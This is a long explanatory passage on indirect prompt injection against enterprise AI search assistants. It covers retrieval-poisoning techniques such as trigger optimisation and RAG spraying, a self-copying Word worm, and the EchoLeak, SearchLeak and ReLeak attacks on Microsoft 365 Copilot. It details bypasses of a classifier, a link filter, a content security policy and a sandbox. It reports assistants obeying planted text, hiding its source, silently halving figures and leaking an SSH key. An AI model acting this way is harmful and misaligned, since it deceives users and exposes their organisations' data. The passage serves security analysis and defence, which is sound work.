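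The rule would also block some legitimate requests. Suppose Asha asks for a summary of her private notes that follows the template in a colleague's guide. The colleague can't read her notes, so the rule stops the template from shaping the summary. RoyChowdhury and colleagues make a similar point about a tutorial on summarising sales reports, where the user wants the system to follow the instructions in the retrieved document.

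The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the number of authors grows. A cautious designer might assume that every retrieved passage influences how the model uses the others, since the model reads them all together. With five passages by five people, each author would then need permission to read the other four passages, for a total of 20 permissions. One missing permission would block the answer. The rule would block the client briefing from OpenAI's announcement, because the client wrote some of the emails and can't read the company's internal Slack channel.

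The system could let Asha vouch for a text, for instance by naming the colleague's template in her question. Information-flow researchers call this endorsement. It would restore much of the lost usefulness, but the system would then depend on Asha's judgement, and she may not notice a hostile line in a long template.

David C recommends an even simpler rule, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's level. This resembles the "low-water mark" policy in MITRE's 1977 report. Under that policy, a program's integrity level falls to the lowest level of anything it has read, and it may then modify only items at or below that level. The report concedes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and has to restart to recover. An assistant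 under David C's rule would have the same problem, since after reading a single email from a client it would lose access to everything the client can't see.

### Is this a failure of the model?

A sceptic could object that the problem has nothing to do with access control, because the permission system worked correctly and the model followed instructions it should have ignored. If an employee fell for a phishing email and sent out a password, the company would probably retrain the employee before it changed its file permissions. And if a future model could always distinguish information from instructions, Mallory's post would have no effect and nobody would need the stricter rule.

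The model's mistake does set off the theft, as the sceptic says, but access control exists to limit the damage when a program or a person misbehaves. Denning wanted a system to stop users from getting forbidden information even by collaborating "in arbitrarily ingenious ways" with people who could read it. MITRE's report describes military rules that hold even for untrusted programs. A search assistant that relies on the model to ignore Mallory has no such limit, so one mistake by the model can expose anything in the context that can be sent out.

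Hardy's compiler is a useful precedent. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Inspecting the compiler alone would not have revealed the fault, which came from combining the customer's choice of file with the compiler's authority. Enterprise search similarly combines a stranger's text with an employee's authority.

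Waiting for a better model is also risky. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to add safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model writes. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, its task may not suit a language model. Even a model that never followed planted instructions could repeat planted falsehoods. Eve's first report contained no instructions, but Copilot still showed Bob its figures alongside the real ones.

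As the objection shows, the stricter rule is hard to apply, because a system has to know which text directed the answer. That happens inside the model, where RoyChowdhury and colleagues found no working mechanism for tracking it. A safeguard outside the model can assume that every retrieved passage influenced the answer, but it will then block many useful answers. If it relies on the model to identify which passages mattered, an attacker who can manipulate the model can also get past the safeguard.

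## How does planted text get retrieved for the right question?

Planted text does nothing until a search returns it. A large company may hold millions of messages and files, and the assistant gives the model only a few chunks of text for each answer, so an attacker's message has to outrank most of the genuine material on the subject. In the Slack demonstration, the attacker did this by naming the service whose key the user would ask for. An outsider who can only send an email has less information about what users will ask.

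### Ranking by similarity

Embeddings work like arrows, and texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Search systems commonly compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Here *q* · *d* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |*q*| and |*d*| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every arrow has length 1, the bottom of the fraction is also 1, so the score is just *q* · *d*.

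The open embedding models that Chang and colleagues tested represent each text with 768 to 4,096 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine chunk A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Genuine chunk B | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Planted chunk, off topic | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
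| Planted chunk, matched to the topic | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936 |

The system sorts the chunks by score and keeps the *k* highest, which is called top-*k* selection. Suppose *k* is 2. If the attacker plants the off-topic chunk, the two genuine chunks fill both places and the attack never reaches the model. If the attacker plants the matched chunk instead, it takes second place and pushes out chunk B. A planted chunk only has to outscore the weakest genuine chunk that would otherwise have made the list, which here means scoring above 0.80.

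An attacker can move a chunk closer to the question by adding words on the question's subject. In a simplified model that Chang and colleagues use for one of their proofs, the embedding of a passage is the sum of the embeddings of its parts. If the instructions alone are at (0, 1) and the added words contribute (0.3, 0), the whole passage is at (0.3, 1). Its similarity to the question is 0.84 / √1.09, or about 0.805, which is just enough for it to be retrieved. This is harder in practice than in two dimensions, because a real embedding has far more directions in which a text can be off topic. But the attacker can still get the instructions retrieved by adding a few words, without changing the instructions themselves.

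### RAG spraying

The attacker often doesn't know what the employee will ask. Ravia observes that a single email occupies one point in the embedding space, so only questions close to that point will retrieve it. To get around this, the attacker can cover many likely topics with many chunks, which Aim Labs calls "RAG spraying". The attacker can send many emails, or one very long email that the system splits into chunks. Aim Labs used the long email in EchoLeak, its attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

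Aim Labs first considered a more elaborate approach, scattering altered copies of the same text across the embedding space. Swapping letters for similar-looking digits or adding random characters shouldn't stop a language model from understanding a passage, but it could change the embedding greatly. In a side experiment with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7. The same model gave a higher score to "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science", two phrases with no obvious connection. Ravia reports only the lowest figure, so it is unclear how common such large shifts are.

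Aim Labs couldn't use this idea against Copilot because the researchers didn't know which embedding model it used, or whether it ranked text by embeddings at all. Without the model, they couldn't work out which altered copies would spread out well. They instead used a cruder method, an email divided into sections, each headed as a complete guide to a common workplace subject such as onboarding, HR questions or leave of absence. Every section repeated the same instructions because the search returns chunks, and retrieving a heading without the instructions would have achieved nothing.

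Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't say how many questions Aim Labs tried or how many of them worked. The test therefore shows that spraying can work against a retriever the attacker knows nothing about, but not how reliably.

### Tests that skipped the search

Researchers had already studied how to get false documents retrieved, a field known as corpus poisoning. *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024, describes an attack meant to make a system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. One version required access to the embedding model's parameters because it used the model's gradients, which show how a small change to a text would alter its score. Another version copied the question to the start of the planted text and worked about as well. For attacks of this kind, the survey *SoK* (2026) reports a 90% success rate with as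 few as five planted documents.

Those attacks planted false facts. In January 2026, Chang and colleagues argued that tests of planted instructions had mostly avoided the hardest step, which is getting the text retrieved. Some researchers put the hostile text in the user's latest email and then had the user ask about the latest email. Others searched a collection that contained only one malicious text, or required the user's question to include special trigger words. These tests show what a model does with planted text it receives, but not whether an ordinary question would retrieve that text.

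To check this, Chang and colleagues planted instructions in 11 collections of documents and asked ordinary questions. The search never returned the planted text. This is a fair criticism of the earlier tests, but the planted text had no particular subject, since it told the model to answer "Yes" to any question. The search would probably be more likely to return a message that names its subject, like the one in the Slack attack.

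### Building a trigger

The attacker in the study can add only one document and can't see the inner workings of any model, but can send text to the embedding model and get its embedding back, as any paying OpenAI customer can. The attacker also knows the question or has guessed it correctly.

The planted text consists of an "attack fragment", which contains the instructions, and a "trigger fragment", usually ten tokens long, which serves only to get the document retrieved. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*¹⁰ ten-token triggers, which would take far too long to try one by one. Chang and colleagues instead use an older technique called the cross-entropy method, which samples triggers at random and gradually favours the tokens that work.

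At first, every token is equally likely at each of the ten positions. The program draws 5,000 triggers, places each before the instructions, and measures how similar the combined text is to the question. It keeps the best fifth. If a token had probability *p* at some position and appears there in a share *s* of the best triggers, its new probability is 0.45*p* + 0.55*s*. The program repeats this for 30 rounds and outputs the best trigger it has found, which reads like a jumble of words on the question's subject with stray punctuation. The search takes at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

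The 11 collections came from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks, and ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents on subjects such as finance, medicine and news. Chang and colleagues planted one document for each of 100 questions per collection and checked whether it reached the top five results. On average, it did so 94.1% of the time with ten-token triggers, 63.0% with five-token triggers and 28.4% with three-token triggers.

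The abstract's figure of "near-100% retrieval" is accurate for eight of the collections but too high for the other three. The rate was 74.0% on MS MARCO (web passages), 77.5% on ArguAna (where the "questions" are whole arguments), and 87.6% on TREC-COVID (medical papers).

The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured this match by the similarity of the fifth-best genuine document to the question, which is the score a planted document has to beat, like the 0.80 in the worked example. On MS MARCO, this score averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. This suggests that a question covered by dozens of relevant company documents is harder to target than an obscure one covered by only a few old emails.

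An attacker may also not need the optimised trigger. Copying the question worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna, but when Chang and colleagues repeated the *PoisonedRAG* set-up with an embedding model called Contriever, a copied question reached the top five between 97% and 100% of the time. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found the same with another small model, BGE-small. On both datasets tested, it retrieved every planted text that contained the question. Optimisation seems to be worth the extra effort mainly when the instructions are far off topic or space is short.

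### Does the attacker need to know the embedding model?

The method worked almost perfectly on all eight embedding models that Chang and colleagues tried, old and new, open and proprietary, when they built the trigger with the same model that ran the search. When the two models differed, results varied widely. Triggers built with one small model in Alibaba's Qwen family worked well on other Qwen models but reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Triggers built with OpenAI's model reached the top five an average of 74% of the time on other models.

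An attacker targeting Copilot would therefore have to guess the embedding model or, as Aim Labs did, use plain topic words that any reasonable search would recognise. Many smaller companies buy embeddings from one of a few providers, so an attacker targeting one of them could well guess right. *TROPT* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of text optimisation, also includes an attack that needs only ordinary customer access to a proprietary model. Its tests added ten passages to the roughly 8 million in MS MARCO.

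### From the search results to a stolen key

Chang and colleagues then tested whether retrieved instructions had any effect. In plain question answering, a single planted document made most of the 11 language models they tested answer "Yes" to nearly any question. The rate of "Yes" answers was lower on MS MARCO, where the search missed the document more often.

They also built email assistants and gave them the Enron emails, a public collection of real company mail. They picked one employee with a long history and used a language model to write ten questions this person might ask, such as how to confirm a deal with a broker. They planted one email for each question. The most damaging version contained an instruction for the assistant to run a program that would send out an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers.

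When several cooperating agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the request, they sent the key in 80% of runs, compared with 2% to 4% for a single GPT-4o agent with the same tools. Chang and colleagues suspect that dividing the work removed a safeguard, because the agent that ran the program never saw the email and treated the request as coming from a trusted teammate.

The 80% figure comes from only ten questions about one person's mailbox, each run five times. The planted email contained both a trigger and a copy of the question, and the trigger alone gave 72%. An assistant that can't run programs couldn't leak a key this way. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more or less likely to follow planted instructions. The retrieval results should stay valid longer because they don't depend on which model writes the answer.

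### Defences at the search stage

Chang and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the planted text out of the results. The first rewords the employee's question before searching, so that a trigger built for the original wording might no longer match. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, but on TREC-COVID the rate fell to about 44%. An attacker who built the trigger against several wordings at once recovered the lost success rate.

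Another defence looks for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, which is how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. Jumbled triggers score high. On a collection of financial questions, planted documents had an average perplexity of 154.1, against 46.6 for genuine ones. But repeated text is easy to predict, so when Chang and colleagues duplicated the planted text within the document, its perplexity dropped to 14.4. They conclude that the filter is useless against an attacker who adapts. That may be too strong, because a filter could also flag text that is unusually predictable, although it might then flag the legal boilerplate and email signatures that companies repeat.

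They also tried removing ten random tokens from each document, but this had no effect because most of the trigger survived. Removing exactly the trigger's tokens did help, but a defender wouldn't know which ones to remove. One of the most common tokens in the financial triggers was "business".

### When the assistant runs several searches

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes assistants that search several times to answer one question. In each round, the model writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Each query depends on everything the model has read so far, so a planted passage that the model reads in one round can influence what it searches for next.

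When an agent rewrites a user's question before searching, it is harder for the attacker to know the query in advance. In the Enron tests, an agent turned a question about how many deal discrepancies occur daily into a search for "deal discrepancies report". The triggers still reached the top five results in at least 98% of cases, presumably because the rewritten query kept the subject. Copied questions were less reliable, and their rate fell to 56% in one task.

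More searches also give planted text more chances to turn up, as *SoK* points out, but they bring in more genuine material too. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the influence of a single planted page, and that attackers do significantly better if they can add one entry to the results of every search. *FORGE* (2026), by contrast, emphasises that one planted document found early can redirect the agent's research plan and lead it to more planted documents.

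Which effect is stronger probably depends on the attacker's goal. A model can reject a false sales figure if nine other sources give the correct one. But accurate sources don't protect against an instruction to put a password in a link, because the model only has to follow it once. Extra searches are therefore likely to help an attacker who wants to steal data.

Deep research agents can leak data without any planted text. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a test called MosaicLeaks, which gave agents 1,001 research tasks that combined private company documents with the public web. An observer who saw only the agents' search queries could work out some of what the private documents contained. Agents that performed better leaked more because they put more detail in their queries.

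### Keywords, recency and popularity

Enterprise search rarely relies on embeddings alone. Many systems combine them with a keyword method called BM25, an approach known as hybrid search. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their attack against hybrid search or against systems in which a second model re-orders the results.

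In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), adding BM25, a keyword search method, to an embedding search blocked every attack that used gradients to craft a pair of planted documents. This may be because text optimized for an embedding model contains few of the words that a keyword search looks for. But in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted text that contained the question disrupted BM25's rankings, and added content could shift hybrid rankings too. An attacker might satisfy both methods by combining a trigger with a copy of the question, as the most successful Enron emails did, but none of these studies tested that combination against hybrid search.

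Other signals don't depend on the text. Microsoft says that Work IQ, the system that supplies Copilot with workplace data, takes account of who collaborates with whom and how often. Administrators can also mark SharePoint sites as authoritative to improve the relevance of Copilot's answers, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages*. If these signals affect ranking, an email from a stranger or a message in a channel that nobody reads should start at a disadvantage. They would offer little protection against a colleague or someone using a colleague's account. A preference for recent items would help attackers, because they can keep sending new emails.

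### A planted text that copies itself

If the assistant copied an outsider's text into the company's own documents, the text would no longer look like it came from outside the company. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, a July 2026 post on his blog En Klype Salt, the data scientist Håkon Måløy showed that this could happen with Copilot for Word.

Måløy hid instructions in a Word document as small white text on a white background. Copilot for Word strips out formatting before it passes text to the model, so the model receives the hidden words like any others. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026), the instructions told Copilot to change the document it was drafting, and in the demonstration Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. They also told Copilot to copy them into the new document and hide them there,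 under the pretext of tracking sources and improving readability. Copilot changed the figures and copied the instructions without telling the user.

The new report then contained the malicious instructions. If a colleague used it as source material for another report, the instructions could run again and copy themselves into that one, even if the original file no longer existed. In Måløy's example, the first document is a market analysis that an employee downloads from a trusted website, unaware that someone has tampered with it.

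The hidden text can reach Copilot in two ways. The user can attach the document, which involves no search, or Copilot can find it in the user's OneDrive while looking for relevant files. Copying is especially useful to an attacker in the second case. A quarterly report by a real employee is full of words that people search for, and it comes from inside the company, so the attacker no longer needs a trigger or a guess about the embedding model. This advantage is smaller if the system indexes the hidden text as a separate chunk, which would have to rank by itself.

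Måløy credits an earlier demonstration, Morris II, with showing that planted text could spread between AI email assistants. Morris II began its emails with ordinary company introductions to help them get retrieved. When Chang and colleagues tried this on their own collections, it almost never worked. Måløy's version avoids the problem by spreading inside documents that people already want to reuse.

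The demonstration altered documents but sent no data out. Smith adds in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that it did not show that opening the file alone triggers anything, and that there is no public evidence that anyone has used the technique against a real organisation.

Microsoft has tried twice to stop the attack. Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026, and a redesigned editing feature that went live on 3 April blocked his original wording. On 9 April he got the attack working again with different wording. Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 14 July, and the next day Måløy reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6. Microsoft told reporters that it had "addressed the findings", which may be true of the specific prompts he submitted. Måløy says the attack still worked when he published, 144 days after his first report.

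Måløy advises people to check a document before giving it to Copilot. Word's Document Inspector finds text with the "hidden" font setting, but Smith notes that it doesn't detect white text on a white background. To reveal that text, a user would have to select the whole document and reset the font colour.

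## How can one email from outside reach a company's internal files?

In January 2025 Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. The attacker needed no account at the company, and the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material and send private data to the attacker's server while displaying its answer. Aim Labs called the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

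Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by the time Aim Labs published it in June 2025. Researchers later found related attacks on the same product: SearchLeak in June 2026 and three attacks called ReLeak in December 2026. Microsoft fixed those too. The later attacks reused parts of the earlier ones, so they are a fairly good test of what each repair achieved.

### What stood in the attacker's way

Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who can't log in to Copilot, has no help from inside the company and can only send text to an employee. The employee uses Copilot at least occasionally, for example to summarise recent emails or find information about a project. The attacker's email is plain text with no malware attached, so an ordinary spam filter has little to detect. According to Ravia, the attacker could send it from any address.

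Microsoft had several safeguards to stop such an email from causing a leak, but EchoLeak got past all of them. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, and a filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. If an image got past the filter, the employee's browser would still block it unless it came from an approved site. Copilot also cited its sources, which might have led a suspicious employee back to the email. Ravia says that many developers consider these safeguards best practice.

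### An email written for a person

Microsoft's XPIA classifier is supposed to block hostile text before the model reads it. XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Aim Labs got past the classifier by wording the email's instructions as if they were meant for the employee. The email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI.

This worked because business email is full of instructions, such as a manager's request for last quarter's figures by Friday. A classifier that blocked every such message would make Copilot useless for email. Ravia considers this kind of attack inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and partly blames a shortage of realistic examples for training classifiers. He doesn't say how many wordings Aim Labs tried before one got through.

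The email also had to turn up in a search. To achieve this, Aim Labs used RAG spraying, the long message with many sections described earlier. Copilot then placed part of the email in the same context as the employee's internal material.

The EchoLeak attacker asked the model for the most sensitive information in its context, without specifying what that was. In the Slack attack, the attacker had to guess which service's key a colleague would ask for. The EchoLeak email didn't depend on such a guess, so the same email might work on employees at many companies.

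However, the attacker had little control over what the email would obtain. Ravia says the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the items Copilot had retrieved and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That context doesn't include everything the employee can open. An employee who asked Copilot about an acquisition would have exposed far more than one who asked about parking.

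Finally, the email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot followed this instruction and did not cite the email. Slack AI had also failed to cite the attacker's message, but in that case the attacker hadn't told it to leave the message out.

### The Markdown form that the filter missed

Copilot can't send email by itself, so Aim Labs needed another way to get the data out. Like PromptArmor in the Slack attack, the researchers had the model write a link to their own server with the stolen data at the end of the address. Copilot's filter was designed to remove links to outside sites before the employee could click them.

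Copilot writes links in Markdown, which allows more than one form. In the usual form, the address comes straight after the words that the reader sees. In the reference form, a short label follows those words, and the address appears elsewhere in the text next to the same label, like a footnote. The filter detected only the usual form, so reference links passed through it, and the program that displayed Copilot's answers then turned them into working links.

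This kind of mistake is easy to make whenever one program checks text and another interprets it. Ravia lists several variations of the reference form that the filter also missed. Adding them to the filter would have helped only until someone found another. A safer filter would check the finished links just before the page displays them, when it no longer matters how the model wrote them.

At this point the attack still needed a click, so Aim Labs replaced the link with an image. The Markdown syntax for the two is almost identical, and the filter also missed reference-style images. A browser automatically contacts each image's address when it displays the page. If that address contains a secret, the server receives it, even if it sends back no picture. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee might have seen only what looked like a broken image.

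### What a content security policy does

Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which stopped the browser from loading the attacker's image. This policy is a list of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page, including which sites the page may load images from. If an image is on any other site, the browser doesn't contact that site, so it sends no data there. The policy works even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions and the link filter has missed the resulting link.

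Copilot's policy allowed images from about 30 sites or groups of sites, most of them belonging to Microsoft services such as SharePoint, Teams and Bing. The attacker's server wasn't among them. But the policy controls only where the browser sends its request, not what the receiving site does next.

Some sites fetch other pages on request, as a chat service might to prepare a link preview. An attacker can exploit such a service by placing one address inside another. The browser sends the request because the outer address belongs to the permitted service. The service then contacts the inner address, which belongs to the attacker and contains the secret. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets someone else's server to make a request.

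Aim Labs searched the permitted sites for a service that would do this and found one in SharePoint. The policy allowed images from any organisation's SharePoint site, including one the attacker had set up. A SharePoint function for embedding outside content would then pass the request on to the attacker's server. But the employee first had to sign in and accept an invitation to the attacker's site, which few people would do for a company they'd never heard of.

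The researchers then found a function in Microsoft Teams that fetched outside content without an invitation. The policy allowed the browser to contact Teams, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. The attack therefore needed no action from the employee beyond asking Copilot a question.

### How new was it?

SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that attackers could have stolen data "without any user interaction". This slightly overstates it, because the employee had to ask Copilot something. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could weaponize against a language-model application, but Willison describes it as an extended variant of a leak that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

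Willison is right about the basic method, which the Slack attack had also used, but EchoLeak removed two major obstacles. The Slack attacker needed an account in the workspace and a colleague who would click a link. The EchoLeak attacker needed neither and could start by sending an employee an email, which almost anyone can do.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. "Weaponizing" is misleading, since the only known users of the attack were the researchers who reported it. They tested it on the real product, so their test is stronger evidence than the mock-ups in earlier academic work, but they published no success rate.

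### Microsoft's repair in 2025

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft did some initial work on it in April, deployed a full fix on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the attack. They also say Microsoft issued "emergency patches", although the repair took about four months.

Customers didn't need to install anything. They also could have done little beforehand, since Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

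Reddy and Gujral describe two changes to Copilot. It now strips reference-style links and embedded images out of content from outside, so the model never sees an attacker's address in those forms. They warn that an attacker could still disguise the instructions, for instance by encoding them. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Such an option could stop EchoLeak completely, but it would also stop Copilot from answering questions about a client's emails, which is one of the main reasons to buy it.

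It is unclear whether Microsoft also changed the Teams function. In any case, Ravia had published the full list of permitted image sites, which included Bing, and anyone could have read it in their own browser.

### SearchLeak: instructions in a link

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that used Bing. Microsoft tracks it as CVE-2026-42824. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack put its instructions in a link that the victim had to click, rather than in text planted in an email or a shared document.

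Many search pages accept a query as part of their web address, so a link can open the page with the search already filled in. Copilot's enterprise search page did too, but Copilot treated the text in the address as instructions and started following them as soon as the page opened, without the victim typing anything. Varonis calls this "parameter-to-prompt injection" and had earlier used it in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported CoSnitch, another attack on the consumer version that used malicious links.

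The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so security tools that block suspicious sites would not normally stop it. The attacker could send the link by email, Teams, Slack or WhatsApp.

SearchLeak also exposes a gap in the stricter access rule discussed earlier, which lets text direct the use of private data only if the text's author may read that data. A system that attributed everything in the search box to the employee would allow the attacker's instructions. To apply the rule correctly, the system would have to distinguish a question the employee typed from one that arrived in a link.

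### What the attacker could search for

SearchLeak let the attacker write the search, while EchoLeak let the attacker take only what was in the conversation. Copilot's enterprise search runs with all of an employee's permissions and covers their mailbox, calendar, SharePoint documents, OneDrive files and other indexed business content.

The demonstration used instructions for Copilot to find an email the victim had received and put its subject line in an image address. Some services put login codes in the subject line. An attacker who already had the victim's password for such a service could request a code and use SearchLeak to read it if the victim clicked the link before the code expired.

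Varonis says the attack could also have exposed salary information, earnings reports and acquisition plans. This is plausible because the search could reach them, although the example Varonis published extracts only one title. The Next Web's headline, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, makes a stronger claim. Draining an inbox would have required fitting a great deal of text into web addresses, which the published example doesn't show.

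### An image that loaded before the clean-up

Microsoft had a safeguard against HTML, the language of web pages, in Copilot's answers. It wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes a browser display HTML as plain text. The browser then shows an image tag as text instead of loading the image.

But Copilot displays its answer while the model is still writing, and it wrapped the answer in a code block only at the end. Until then, the browser treated the answer as ordinary HTML and requested an image as soon as its tag appeared. By the time Copilot added the code block, the browser had already sent the request.

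Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two events happens first. It would have been easy to miss in testing, because the finished answer showed the tag as harmless text, as Microsoft intended. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of an answer before the browser displays it. That is the right fix for this flaw, although it makes filtering harder because a tag may arrive in several pieces.

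### How Bing passed the data on

The content security policy still restricted which sites the browser could contact, but it allowed Bing. Bing's image search lets a user supply a picture's web address, and Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. In SearchLeak, the image tag pointed to this feature and gave it an address on the attacker's server that contained the email's title. When the browser contacted Bing, Bing's servers requested that address, and the attacker read the title in their own server's log.

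This was the same trick as in EchoLeak, but with a different Microsoft service. Varonis advises companies to treat any permitted site that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data to leak. The advice is sound but takes a lot of work to follow, because one policy entry can cover many related sites with many functions, and the people who maintain Copilot's policy may not know what another team has added to Bing or Teams.

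### A critical flaw with a medium score

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, labels SearchLeak "Critical", which is Microsoft's own judgement of its severity. But the advisory also gives it 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard.

The formula adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the attack is. The advisory rates the loss of confidentiality as high and finds no effect on the integrity or availability of data, which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. It rates the attack as possible over a network, simple to carry out and open to someone without an account, but dependent on an action by the victim. The second number is therefore:

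8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The total is about 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. The final factor, 0.62, represents the victim's click. If the attack had needed no action by the victim, that factor would have been 0.85 and the score 7.5. The formula doesn't account for how much company data Copilot can access, so Microsoft's label may be the better guide for customers.

According to the advisory, nobody had exploited the flaw, Microsoft had "fully mitigated" it, and customers did not need to do anything. The advisory does not specify what Microsoft changed. It classifies the flaw as command injection, a long-established category for programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a command. The category fits the image tag quite well but fits the instructions in the link less well, because they were mostly ordinary English, and a request to search someone's email has no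 special characters to remove.

### ReLeak: three more attacks by email

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs. The network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

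All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with the attacker sending an email that contained hidden instructions. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the instructions took effect when the employee made a normal request that led Copilot to search that email. The employee did not have to open the email, click a link or approve any permission. Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection classifier failed to block any of the three attacks, more than a year after EchoLeak was disclosed.

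Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the researchers used AI agents, under human direction, to write test scenarios, study Copilot's refusals, and adjust the next tests. A classifier that stops most wordings offers less protection if an attacker can use agents to easily try hundreds of them and learn from each refusal. Microsoft can use the same method to test Copilot, with the advantage of seeing how it works inside.

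### Through an image again

In one of the attacks, CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential information in an image address. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request, including the confidential information, to the attacker's server. Antipov points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click.

Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated on 4 June. Cato AI Labs reported its three attacks between 29 July and 20 August, so data could still leave through Bing at least several weeks later. Microsoft may have closed one Bing feature and the researchers found another, or it may have fixed the search page and the late clean-up without changing Bing.

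Varonis says that SearchLeak needed all three of its flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. But fixing only one leaves the others available to the next attacker. ReLeak, for example, used an email instead of SearchLeak's malicious link, but used Bing in the same way.

### Through a saved file

The attack numbered CVE-2026-124132 used Copilot's ability to create documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Copilot stored the file in OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's servers process new files in the background. While processing the file, the servers contacted the link's address, which sent the data to the attacker.

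Antipov reports that in the researchers' tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so closing the browser after a strange answer wouldn't have prevented it. It happened even if the employee never opened the file.

Slack's link previews work similarly, in that a server visits a link nobody has clicked. In this attack, unlike in EchoLeak, the employee's browser played no part in sending the data. A content security policy applies only to a browser, so even a perfect one would not have stopped the attack. Cleaning the answer on the screen would not have stopped it either, because the link was in the file.

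### Through a program that should have been offline

Copilot can also write and run short Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a faulty or hostile program from doing damage. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. If that had been true, a program written on an attacker's instructions could have read the data it was given but not sent it anywhere.

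Cato AI Labs broke the network isolation and sent confidential data directly from the sandbox to an outside server. This attack, CVE-2026-78501, needed neither an image nor a relay. The failure is more worrying than the link filter's because a block on network traffic doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. David C recommends this kind of safeguard outside the model, and it should have worked regardless of what the model wrote. The idea remains sound, but such blocks probably need testing like any other software.

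Customers can also build their own assistants with two Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. These assistants can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected these assistants.

Microsoft rated this flaw "Critical" and raised its CVSS score from 7.4 to 8.6. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that exposes confidential data beyond the component where it starts scores 7.4 if the victim has to do something and 8.6 if not. Microsoft may therefore have changed its mind about whether asking Copilot a question counts as an action by the victim, but other combinations of ratings can produce the same scores. Faisal notes that the catalogue entries for the other two flaws were only reserved when Cato published, and Antipov could not confirm public scores for them.

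### What the repairs closed

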